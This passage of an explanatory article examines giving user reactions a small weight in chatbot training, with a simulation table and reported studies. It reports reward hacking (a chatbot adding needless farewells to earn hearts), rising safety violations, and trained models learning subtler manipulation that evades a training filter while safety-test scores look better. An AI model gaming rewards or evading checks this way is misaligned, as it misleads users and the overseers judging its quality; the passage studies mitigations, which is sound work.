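The simplest precaution is to give reactions a small weight alongside a better measure. To see why this can work, suppose the developer in the first example also has a helpfulness score, equal to quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The developer again picks the best of 16 answers, this time by

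combined score = helpfulness score + *w* × reaction score

where *w* is the weight on reactions. The table shows the average gain in true quality.

| Weight on reactions | Appeal unrelated to quality | Correlation of −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 1.23 |
| 0.3 | 1.31 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| Reactions only | 0.79 | −0.22 |

If appeal is unrelated to quality, a small weight on reactions helps a little, because they contain some information that the helpfulness score lacks. If appeal and quality conflict, a small weight does little damage. A large weight lowers quality in both cases. The best weight depends on how appeal and quality are related among the answers the model can now produce. Training changes those answers, so the developer has to keep measuring the relationship.

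The same example shows why the fall in Meta's helpfulness score does not prove that users got worse answers. With unrelated appeal, raising the weight from 0 to 0.3 cuts the gain in the helpfulness score from 2.50 to 2.33, even though true quality improves. Any score tends to fall when training gives it less weight. To measure the change in quality, Meta would have needed something not used in training, such as expert reviews of a random sample of responses. The needless farewells are better evidence of a real decline, because readers could see what was wrong with the responses.

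Meta's milder version suggests that small weights can limit the damage in practice. The researchers saw no repeated farewells from it, though "bye" still appeared almost three times as often as in the original. Helpfulness also seemed to fall faster as hearts increased. It dropped by 0.07 points over the first 9.7% gain in hearts, or 0.007 points per percentage point, and by about 0.010 points per percentage point over the next 18.3. The heart figures are too uncertain to establish this difference, but the example predicts a faster decline of this kind when appeal and quality conflict.

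Scoring helpfulness and safety separately limited the rise in safety violations but did not prevent it. Han and colleagues needed the safety score partly because users seldom give hearts to refusals, so the heart model gave low scores to even appropriate ones. Filtering unsafe examples out of that model's training data helped only marginally. With the safety score in place, the violation rate still rose from 11.4% to 12.8% in the milder version and 12.7% in the other.

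Developers can block some shortcuts more easily because they know about them in advance. Han and colleagues made sure that their heart model favored longer responses only weakly (a correlation of 0.10). Average length then changed by no more than 2% in either version, so the chatbot did not gain hearts by writing longer responses. They had not anticipated the goodbyes. To address these, they proposed, but did not test, giving a response credit for hearts only if its helpfulness score was high enough. A farewell would then earn credit when the user was leaving, but not in reply to a greeting.

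Williams and colleagues tested two remedies and found neither reliable. Adding examples of safe behaviour throughout training reduced the harm only slightly, but it improved the models' results on safety tests, so a developer could wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked. Having a language model remove problematic conversations from the training data was somewhat more effective, but in some settings the trained model then learned subtler manipulation that the filter did not catch. Because a model can learn to evade a filter used in training, the developer needs a different check to find out whether the filter worked.

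Developers can also keep reactions out of training and use them only to look for problems. Han and colleagues suggest blocking any release that the heart model predicts will lower the rate of heart reactions, as long as separate checks cover helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They warn against using the heart model alone because it mostly measures positive tone. Blocking releases is still a mild form of selection. A company that chooses among many candidates by predicted hearts will also favour appeal, as the developer does when picking one of 16 answers. Requiring a minimum rate creates less of this pressure than choosing the candidate with the most predicted hearts.
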